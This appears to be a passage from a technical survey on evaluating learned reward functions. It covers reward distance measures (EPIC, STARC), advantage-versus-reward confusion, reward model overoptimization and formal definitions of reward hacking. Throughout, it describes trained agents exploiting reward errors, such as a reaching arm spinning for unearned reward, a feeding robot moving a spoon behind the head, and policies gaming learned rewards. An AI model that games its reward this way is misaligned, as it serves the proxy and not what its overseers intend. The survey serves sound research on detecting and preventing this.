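loss ≤ U·(highest return − lowest return)·D, for every such pair of policies

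loss ≥ L·(highest return − lowest return)·D, for at least one such pair

The highest and lowest returns are those that any policy can get under the benchmark reward. A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large loss is possible whenever the distance is large.

EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its upper bound is proportional to the size of the reward, not to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose every policy loses 1,000 on its first step whatever it does, and can then earn either 0 or 1. A policy's choices can lose it at most 1, but a bound based on the size of the reward could allow a far larger loss and would be useless. Skalse and colleagues also prove that two rewards can have an EPIC distance above zero and still rank all policies identically, so a positive EPIC distance doesn't always mean that a loss is possible.

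### Why the lower bound does not contradict Gleave and colleagues

Gleave and colleagues wrote that "no reward distance can lower bound regret in arbitrary environments." Their example is an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes. If the reward depends only on the states, all policies earn the same average return, so regret is zero however different the two rewards are.

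Skalse and colleagues' result is consistent with this because a STARC distance is defined for one environment. In the random environment, the canonical form turns every reward of this kind into zero, so the distance between any two of them is zero. In a different environment, the same two rewards may be far apart. Gleave and colleagues' remark rules out a single number that is a lower bound in every environment, which STARC is not meant to provide.

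The lower bound also concerns the worst pair of policies, not the policy that training produces. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, the wrong learned reward swapped the order of B and C but still led the agent to A. That reward is about 0.60 from the user's values on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not much closer than an unrelated reward would be. A large loss is possible, as the lower bound implies, because the learned reward favours a policy that goes to C over one that goes to B, but the trained policy goes to A and loses nothing.

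### STARC in practice

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the canonical form above. Measuring size and distance differently raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The improvement over EPIC and DARD is real but modest, and each environment had only 32 states.

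The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated reaching arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance from the benchmark to a shaped version of itself, which should be 0. The estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. A random reward came out at 1.38 and the benchmark with its sign reversed at 1.71, so the ranking was right, but the numbers were much too high. Skalse and colleagues think this happened because the calculation adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance. Someone with one learned reward and nothing to rank it against would learn little from an estimate of 0.90.

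Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object to STARC's need for V, because estimating it can take about as much work as the policy training that these distances were supposed to avoid. They also show that EPIC becomes less reliable when transitions are missing from the data. In a 10-by-10 grid, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more transitions between squares. In a smaller simulated example, they repeatedly shaped the same reward at random and calculated one canonical value, which shaping should not change. The value stayed the same when the sample included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of them missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their own distance, SRRD, adds terms so that the averages rely more on transitions in the data, and it was more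 stable.

### Reading the distances in recent papers

EPIC is still used despite these criticisms. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned models that score how well a camera image matches a written goal. They did this without using the benchmark reward, for instance by teaching the models that a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right by the same amount should get similar scores. EPIC distances from the benchmark fell on all four tasks, from 0.43 to 0.28 for balancing a pole but only from 0.34 to 0.31 for a reaching arm. Policies also learned faster with the tuned rewards. Reporting both EPIC distance and learning speed is good practice, because either could mislead by itself.

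Published distances are easier to interpret when converted back into correlations, using ρ = 1 − 2D². *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports a distance of 0.49 for its method on opening a door. This is the best of the four methods compared, but it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.52 with the hand-written reward. One of the older methods has a distance of 0.7071, which corresponds to zero correlation. On a furniture-assembly task, the new method's distance of 0.07 corresponds to a correlation of 0.99, but with labels for the stages of the task rather than a hand-written reward.

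The states in this evaluation came from a policy trained with expert demonstrations. Their coverage is close to the expert coverage under which Mirage passed, so the figures provide little evidence of whether the rewards contain loopholes outside competent behaviour.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are roughly unrelated, and gives their STARC distance as 0.5. With Euclidean distance, the calculation it describes would give 0.71, as in EPIC. A reader who took 0.5 to mean that a learned reward is unrelated to the benchmark reward would judge many learned rewards too harshly.

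### Measures used in human-robot interaction

Researchers who study robots that adapt to people often use simpler measures. They usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a path's length and jerkiness, so learning the reward means learning the weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews how this field evaluates its methods and finds two main classes of measure.

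Parameter-based measures compare the learned weights with the user's weights. The most common is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 when they are proportional. Reward-based measures score the best path under the learned weights by its reward under the user's weights, often as a share of the most that any path could get.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora's counterexample is a robot that drives at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. The user gives path length and jerk a weight of 0.5 each. Estimate A sets these weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B sets them to 0.6 and 0.4. Both estimates have an alignment of 0.98, but on one route the path chosen under A has a regret of 0.08 and the path chosen under B has a regret of 0.52. On a second route with a different destination, A has a regret of 0.17 and B has none. An experimenter who tested only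 the first route would therefore have picked the estimate that does worse on the second.

They prove that both problems can be arbitrarily bad. The loss can be unlimited at any alignment below 1, however close, and an agent can do nearly perfectly on a training route and still earn almost none of the available reward on a test route.

Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also simulated three tasks. The average correlation between alignment and the share of reward obtained was between 0.41 and 0.45. The correlation between results on training and test versions was 0.44 for the driving robot and 0.48 for a simulated car, but 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. They drew the estimated weights at random instead of learning them, so the results include many estimates that a competent method would never produce. The correlations for real methods could be quite different.

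The correlation that EPIC uses to compare two weighted-sum rewards equals the alignment of their weights if the features vary independently and by equal amounts over the coverage distribution, and shaping plays no part. EPIC improves on alignment by accounting for how the features vary in practice and by removing shaping. But it still does not account for which path a planner will choose, so a small change in distance can accompany a sudden change in behaviour.

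### When the benchmark is missing or wrong

All these distances require a ground-truth reward to compare against. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data that already contain ground-truth rewards, which most applications of reward learning lack. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also avoid policy training when they have a benchmark reward, but they use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare how the two rewards rank whole trajectories.

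To get around the problem, Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in reward to a large set of human data and measuring distances from that. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But it is hard to know how far the stand-in is from the true reward. They also suggest training rewards by several methods and seeing which ones cluster together, on the theory that a result many methods reach is more likely to be right. That is reasonable if the methods make independent mistakes. But if all the rewards were learned from evaluators fooled by a robot hand, they could agree closely and all be wrong about grasping.

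Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used a more direct comparison for a simulated humanoid learning to kneel or do the splits, tasks for which they had no coded reward. People labelled a set of states as achieving the goal or not, and the researchers calculated the EPIC distance between the learned reward and these labels. They report that this distance correlated well with the performance of trained policies. The labels don't show which of two failed attempts is closer to success, but they come from a person's view of the goal rather than a convenient formula.

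A small distance also proves little if the benchmark reward is wrong. In CoastRunners, a learned reward that perfectly copied the game's points would have a distance of zero, while one that correctly rewarded finishing the race would have a larger distance.

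## Theory and small examples: wrong rewards with good policies, accurate rewards with bad ones

The Mirage reward matched the benchmark reward almost everywhere but still produced policies that failed. Other rewards produce good policies even though most of their values are wrong. In small environments, researchers can work out exactly how these mismatches arise, and in some cases they have proved when they must occur. The results depend on how the policy is trained and which situations it can reach.

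### A reward for the absence of a goal

Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model for a gridworld shown as 11-by-11 greyscale images. The agent has to reach a goal block that appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The benchmark reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. They fitted the model directly to these rewards on an expert's moves, which should be easier than learning from comparisons.

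The model receives an image from before each move and one from after it. To apply the benchmark's rule, it would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent is there in the second. But Michaud and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel affected the output and found that the first image hardly mattered. They guessed that the model had learned a simpler rule, which is to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules always agree in this gridworld because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

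They tested the guess with hand-made images. With no goal block, the model gave close to 1. With a block in each corner and the agent on one of them, it gave about 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, it gave a large negative number.

They then trained policies in a gridworld with goals in both corners. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative everywhere else. Policies trained on it still earned almost the same benchmark return as policies trained on the benchmark reward, presumably because reaching a goal gave more reward than not reaching one. This was partly luck, because if the extra block had pushed the outputs up instead of down, and reaching a goal ended the episode, the agent might have earned more reward by wandering around.

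The learned reward would still fail in a gridworld that contained the goal-destroying object, because the agent could remove every goal block and then receive a reward of about 1 on each later step. The hand-made image without a goal block revealed this problem, which would not show up if more policies were trained in the two existing gridworlds.

### Advantages mistaken for rewards

The usual fitting formula assumes that teachers compare the summed rewards of two clips, although regret seems to predict human choices better. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what the software learns if teachers actually compare regret. The answer is the optimal advantage:

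A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

V\*(s) is the best possible return from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a there and acting perfectly afterwards. An action's advantage is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. The software fits numbers whose sums predict the teacher's choices, so it learns the advantages and treats them as rewards.

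In the earlier row of four squares, the agent loses 1 for each move and earns 100 for the step into the goal. Moving right is always best, so its advantage is 0. Moving left has an advantage of −2, because the agent loses 1 on that move and another 1 coming back. The step into the goal also has an advantage of 0, so the 100 does not appear in the learned numbers. A policy trained on them still goes straight to the goal, because any move left loses 2.

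Knox and colleagues prove that using exact optimal advantages as the reward preserves the best policies. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can get a total reward above 0, and a policy gets 0 only by always choosing actions that were best under the original reward. When actions have deterministic results, the advantage is the original reward after potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential.

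This shaping also speeds up learning, because the agent finds out immediately whether an action was a mistake. In 100 small gridworlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward. A similar effect may have helped the agent that learned Enduro from human teachers.

Estimated advantages can go wrong because comparisons do not determine their overall level. Suppose the estimates in the row of squares are all too high by 1.5. A move right earns 1.5 and a move left earns −0.5, so each trip back and forth earns 1, and the best policy under these estimates never enters the goal. If the estimates are too high by only 0.5, a trip back and forth loses 1 and the agent finishes as it should. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state goes right in both cases. Knox and colleagues recommend this simpler method if teachers do judge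 by regret.

They extend the example to any loop, a series of moves that ends where it started. If some loop has a positive total reward, the best policy under the learned reward avoids ending the episode, which is a problem when the agent is supposed to finish. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy ends the episode, which is a problem when the agent is supposed to keep going. This reasoning assumes no discounting and deterministic moves.

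Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023, preprint) tested the loop rule by comparing the simpler method with training on the estimates as rewards, in 1,080 runs on 90 gridworlds. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, where every step has a reward of zero. This moves the estimates part of the way towards the right level.

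All the teachers in these experiments were simulated, and they judged behavior by regret, with or without random errors. Judging it differently can be disastrous. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, so it measures how good it is to be in a state without subtracting the value of the previous state.

The example has three states, with numbers chosen only for illustration. The first state gives a reward of 0, and an agent trying to leave it has a one-in-ten chance per step of reaching the second. The second gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can move from there to the third, which gives 11 and returns it to the first. The best policy always tries to move to the next state and averages a reward of 0.83 per step.

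If we set the value of the first state to 0, the other two are worth 8.3 and 10.2. An agent rewarded with these values does best to stay in the second state and collect 8.3 per step, because going round averages only 1.5. The true reward for staying is −1 per step. The second state is valuable only as a way to reach the third, so the advantage function gives −1.8 for staying there.

### Errors that speed up training

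A learned reward can also affect how quickly a policy improves. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the increase in true reward during training.

They analyse a language model that answers a single prompt from a finite list of possible answers. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The training method is policy gradient, which adjusts the scores in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. If the answers share no parameters, each score changes at the rate

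π(y)·(r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. An answer's score rises if its reward is above average, but the rise is slow if the answer is unlikely.

One of their experiments gives the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. The table uses these rewards with invented starting probabilities and a single bad answer. The last two columns give the initial rate of change of each score.

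| Answer | True reward | Starting probability | Training on true rewards | Training with the mediocre answer at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | +0.003 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.93 | +0.099 | −0.019 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.06 | −0.102 | −0.001 |

With the true rewards, the average reward starts at 0.69. The mediocre answer's reward is only slightly above this average, but the answer is so likely that its score rises about 32 times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer's probability therefore falls to about 0.1% before it recovers. If the mediocre answer is wrongly given a reward of −1, the average starts at −0.98 and only the best answer's score rises. The best answer then reaches a probability of one half more than a hundred times sooner than with the true rewards.

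Theorem 1 generalises this. Let t be the time training takes to come within a chosen distance of the highest reward using the true rewards, and let t′ be the time it takes when the mediocre answer gets the lowest reward. Then for any T, however large,

t − t′ ≥ T

if the best answer's starting probability p is small enough. In the proof, the mediocre answer absorbs almost all the probability, and the updates then become tiny. Getting away from it takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while the direct route takes at most a constant times 1/p. The ratio between these bounds grows very slowly: p has to shrink by a factor of ten trillion for it to grow tenfold. The real ratio may be much larger, as it is in the invented example.

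The theorem's conditions are narrow. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad answers must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best answer must start below about one in a million. The mediocre answer therefore starts with at least 92%. The proof also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from sampled answers and would hardly ever sample the best one. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends, however, in small experiments with sampled gradients. In this setting, a policy trained on the true rewards can still reach the best answer eventually, so the reward error mainly helps when training cannot run that long.

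The result also changes when answers share parameters. If the best and mediocre answers are similar, raising the score of one also raises the other, and rewarding the mediocre answer may even be necessary for the policy to reach the best one. If their features point in opposite directions, the mediocre answer delays the policy longer and may stop it from ever reaching the best answer.

Swapping the true and learned rewards makes the helpful error harmful. Suppose the middle answer is really worth −1 but the learned reward gives it 0.8. The learned reward still ranks the best answer first, so a perfect optimiser would find the right policy. In practice, training can stall on the middle answer for a very long time.

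### Errors about answers the policy rarely gives

Some errors in the learned reward make almost no difference. The average learned reward never falls during this kind of training, so an answer whose learned reward is below the starting average will generally not gain probability. In the example, giving the bad answer −0.5 instead of −1 would do little harm. An error that puts the best answer below the starting average does matter.

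Errors about very unlikely answers can also be benign. Proposition 2 compares a policy trained on the true rewards with one trained on rewards that are wrong for some set of answers. The probabilities that the two policies give to any group of answers differ by at most ε up to time T, provided that the wrongly rewarded answers start with a combined probability of no more than

2ε / (Δ·exp(10·B²·T))

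Here Δ is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature vector, which is 1 in the simple case. The proof uses the fact that an answer's effect on the update is proportional to its probability, so unlikely answers hardly affect the others, and their own probabilities grow slowly.

This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, it covers misjudged answers with a starting probability of up to about 4.5 in ten million if T is 1, but only 2 in a hundred billion if T is 2. An error that is harmless early in training may therefore matter later, as the false goal in the Mirage reward probably did.

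### Accurate reward models that train failing policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether a reward model that predicts comparisons well also trains good policies. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 synthetic comparisons, trained new policies on it, and averaged the results over three runs.

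| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with benchmark reward | Return with learned reward | Return with benchmark reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

(Both return columns give the benchmark return.)

Poor policy training does not explain these results, because on all three tasks the failing policies earned more learned reward than the policies trained on the benchmark reward. In the reaching task, for example, they earned 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the benchmark-trained policies.

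The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training data, high joint speeds were slightly more common in states with high reward, so the model gave a little reward for speed. The arm could collect a lot of this reward by spinning far faster than anything in the data. Joint angles and speeds are distractor features, inputs that the benchmark reward doesn't use. Removing them from the model's input drastically improved the policies, and performance got worse almost in proportion to how many were left in.

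The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the face. Suppose the spoon's position is +10 in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 behind the head. A reward for being close to the mouth and a reward for a low position value both rank 0 above +10, so comparisons made in front of the face cannot distinguish them. But the second reward is higher behind the head than at the mouth. Removing distractor features did not help here, because the spoon's position does matter.

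Missing information caused a different failure. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the benchmark reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so that view was enough for feeding someone but not for learning what the teacher was rewarding.

Higher accuracy did not reliably indicate a better reward model. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. EPIC distances also depended on where Tien and colleagues measured them. Models trained on noisy answers were closer to the benchmark than models trained on clean ones when measured on the data used to fit the rewards, but further away when measured on the states that the trained policies visited.

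Tien and colleagues fitted each reward once, so no teacher could correct the new behaviour. They also tried penalising policies for leaving the training data, but performance got even worse because the policies exploited the penalty too.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses gridworlds that make this kind of confusion easy to see. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward calm water, and an agent can get this reward by standing still anywhere.

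Results differed widely between runs. With ordinary preference learning, the return on the simplest task averaged 12.9 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Chen and colleagues' method, which chooses comparisons that should reduce uncertainty about the reward, averaged 18.1 with a standard deviation of 2.2. They attribute the differences between methods mainly to how often a run learned the wrong goal. The statistical evidence for an improvement is fairly weak, but a single successful run would have been a poor test of ordinary preference learning.

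### Low average error with high regret

A learned reward can fit its training data closely and still lead to high regret, as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) states. A one-step choice shows why. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10, and another outcome, worth 0, appears once in every thousand recordings. The learned reward is correct except that it assigns 20 to the rare outcome. Its average error is only 0.02, but the best policy under it always chooses the rare outcome and has a regret of 10. If that outcome appeared once in a million recordings, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would still be 10.

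If no outcome's learned reward is off by more than ε, regret in a one-step choice is at most 2ε, because the best outcome can look worse by ε and another can look better by ε. A low average error also limits regret if the data cover every outcome well. If every outcome makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is δ, no single error can exceed δ/p, so regret is at most 2δ/p. If p is one in a thousand, this bound guarantees regret below 1 only when the average error is below 0.0005. These calculations assume a perfect optimiser and a reward that needs no rescaling or shaping.

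John Wentworth used the 2ε argument in a comment on a blog post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that the important failures come from cases where a measure stops tracking the goal altogether, not from small errors spread everywhere. His example was a British bounty on dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes.

The paper explains how true return can rise at first and then fall. It represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which return increases. If the learned and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the learned direction initially raises both returns. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, which may lower the true return.

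Given a limit on the angle between the two rewards, one can stop training before the true return could start to fall, but stopping this early can lose a lot of reward. The method also assumes a finite environment and an optimiser that always moves in the direction of steepest ascent.

In reply to Wentworth, a researcher on the project explained that the angle counts all states and actions equally. In many familiar failures, the two rewards are close only in the situations that one policy visits, so the angle between them would be large. The feeding robot's reward may be an example, since it looked accurate only on recordings from in front of the face.

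### Why almost every learned reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a learned or simplified reward is safe to optimise by any route. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a policy change that raises one return can never lower the other. The definition assumes nothing about how training moves from one policy to the next.

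Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and that makes a fixed choice of which rooms to clean. If each clean room is worth 1 but the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable. If it is rewarded only for the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less. Ignoring small differences in the rooms' values can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the kitchen alone is worth more than both together.

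These safe cases disappear once a policy can choose at random. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 10, 6 and 0, and the learned reward ranks them in the same order but values them at 10, 2 and 0. Always choosing the middle outcome has a true return of 6 and a learned return of 2. Tossing a coin between the other two has a return of 5 under both rewards, so the learned reward ranks the coin toss above the middle outcome even though its true return is lower. The learned reward avoids every disagreement of this kind only if it places the middle outcome exactly 60% of the way from the worst to the best, which makes it a rescaled copy of the true reward.

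Skalse and colleagues prove a result for any environment with finitely many states and actions. If all policies are allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. The same is true if only near-optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones, are allowed, because both sets still contain small continuous changes of behaviour in every direction. But for a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every reward can be paired with a different reward so that the two are unhackable.

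They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. But they say their definition is arguably too strict, because it treats a tiny loss the same as a catastrophe and includes pairs of policies that training would never produce. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if solving climate change would earn it nothing, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

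*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* restates. Under this definition, a learned reward that correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

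In Shang and colleagues' beneficial error, always giving the mediocre answer has a true return of 0.8 and a learned return of −1, while tossing a coin between the best and bad answers returns 0 under both rewards. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable under the strict definition. It is not hackable under the later definition if we use the starting policy in the table as the reference, because the best policy under the learned reward always gives the best answer, even though the correlation is only about 0.07. The harmful version, in which training stalls on an answer worth −1, also counts as not hackable under the later definition, which depends only on the policy that a perfect optimiser would find.

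## Language models and robots: whether an accurate reward model predicts a good policy

Nobody has coded a score for how helpful a language model's answer is, so experimenters can't hide the score during training and check the policy against it afterwards, as they do with Atari games. Instead, they usually have a set of comparisons between answers. They judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score, and hope that a more accurate reward model will train a better policy. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether it does, partly because each needs a substitute for the missing score.

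### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the most common substitute for the true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of answers, fitted smaller reward models to those labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

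They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. One way to optimise is best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest learned reward. For this method, the gain in gold reward roughly followed

gain = d·(α − β·d)

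where α and β are constants for each reward model. (For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.) Picking the best of N answers gives a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain then peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain drops to 0.75, even though the chosen answer has a higher learned reward than before.

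Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model both to label the training data and to grade the final policies, much as a synthetic teacher does in a robot task. Later studies also grade policies with a gold model, but they often test reward models that weren't trained on its labels. In those cases, low ranking accuracy means only that the two reward models rank responses differently.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

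Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by flipping a different share of the labels in the training data. Each took a turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they calculated

share of gain kept = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

Here J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised for the other reward model and π\* is the policy optimised for the gold model itself. If optimising for the gold model raises the gold reward from 2 to 6, and optimising for the other model raises it from 2 to 5, the share is 0.75. (Wen and colleagues use this as an estimate of regret, although higher is better.)

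The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Each point of learned reward gained by selection is then worth an average of q points of gold reward, where q is the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the gold score and noise combined. They calculated the link between q and accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact form:

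accuracy = 1 − arccos(√q) / π

An accuracy of 60% gives a q of about 0.10, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. Under these assumptions, accuracy alone determines how much of the gain is real, and more optimisation never lowers the gold reward.

Some of the best-of-N results fitted this pattern. When the gold model had learned from unflipped labels, the reward it gave hardly fell as selection became stronger. When it had learned from data with 15% of the labels flipped, the reward it gave eventually fell when nearly any other reward model did the selecting, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The second result is hard to interpret because that gold model had learned from many wrong labels. A reward model trained on clean labels therefore counts as inaccurate wherever it avoids the gold model's mistakes.

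The choice of test comparisons also matters. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test paired highly ranked answers with middling ones. For best-of-N selection, pairs of middling and poor answers worked better. Wen and colleagues argue that PPO optimises harder and moves the policy towards answers with high gold reward, so the reward model needs to rank good answers correctly.

### Selecting answers and training on the reward

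*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests reward models on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills, and uses no gold reward model. Most questions come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The paper then compares the benchmark results with how well the reward models did in use, which it measures mainly on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming.

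In the test of best-of-N selection, Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and task performance was 0.87.

They also trained Tulu 3 with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. These policies averaged about 60 on the tasks, up from 54.1 before PPO.

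Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues had built these from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy was a version of Tulu 3. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, but the difference in their later training was enough to make performance drop sharply. Performance also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise applying the top reward model's training recipe to a model related to one's own policy, rather than simply downloading that reward model for reinforcement learning.

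They report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. If performance rose and then fell during training, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reported figure would come from near the peak. Someone without test tasks to check against might not know when to stop training.

### One reward model with four different policies

Shang and colleagues tested their theory of harmful, benign and beneficial errors on language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained four of these language models with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, to provide the gold reward. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 for all four language models, and in some cases negative.

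The table shows the gains for four of the reward models, with each one's ranking accuracy in brackets. OffsetBias had the highest accuracy of the 13 and RM-Gemma the lowest. The gains can be compared only within a row.

| Policy | OffsetBias (86.4%) | GRM (85.0%) | InternLM2 (82.8%) | RM-Gemma (77.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.220 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.376 | 0.457 | −1.945 | 0.403 |
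| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 2.187 | 2.257 | −0.969 | 2.011 |

The least accurate reward model, RM-Gemma, trained a better policy than the most accurate, OffsetBias, in three of the four cases. InternLM2 improved OLMo more than any of the other 12 reward models did, but made the smaller Llama model and the Qwen model much worse than before training. GRM ranked eleventh of the 13 for OLMo but first for the other three policies. Each reward model has the same accuracy whichever policy it trains, so no rule based on accuracy alone could have predicted these reversals.

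Shang and colleagues tried to improve the measure by taking the policy into account. Training seldom favours answers whose learned reward is below the policy's average, so their "harm-aware" accuracy does not count a ranking error when all the worse answers fall below that average. For both Llama models, choosing by the new measure led to the best reward model, GRM, whereas choosing by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% and 18% of the best available gain. For OLMo, choosing by the new measure lost 22%, compared with 16% for ordinary accuracy. The new measure usually correlated better with the gains, but still only weakly.

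A reward can also rank answers correctly but train a policy badly. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both. Neither reward scored an incomplete answer above a complete one. But when one constraint was much easier than the other, the policy trained with half points could learn only the easy one. The policy trained with the all-or-nothing reward learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest, probably depending on whether it happened to produce enough complete answers early on.

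### Accuracy that decays during training

Reward models usually learn from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that this leads to errors even with unlimited data. A network that can't represent the true reward exactly fits it best where it has the most data. As the policy changes, it writes more answers of kinds that were rare in that data, where the fit is worse.

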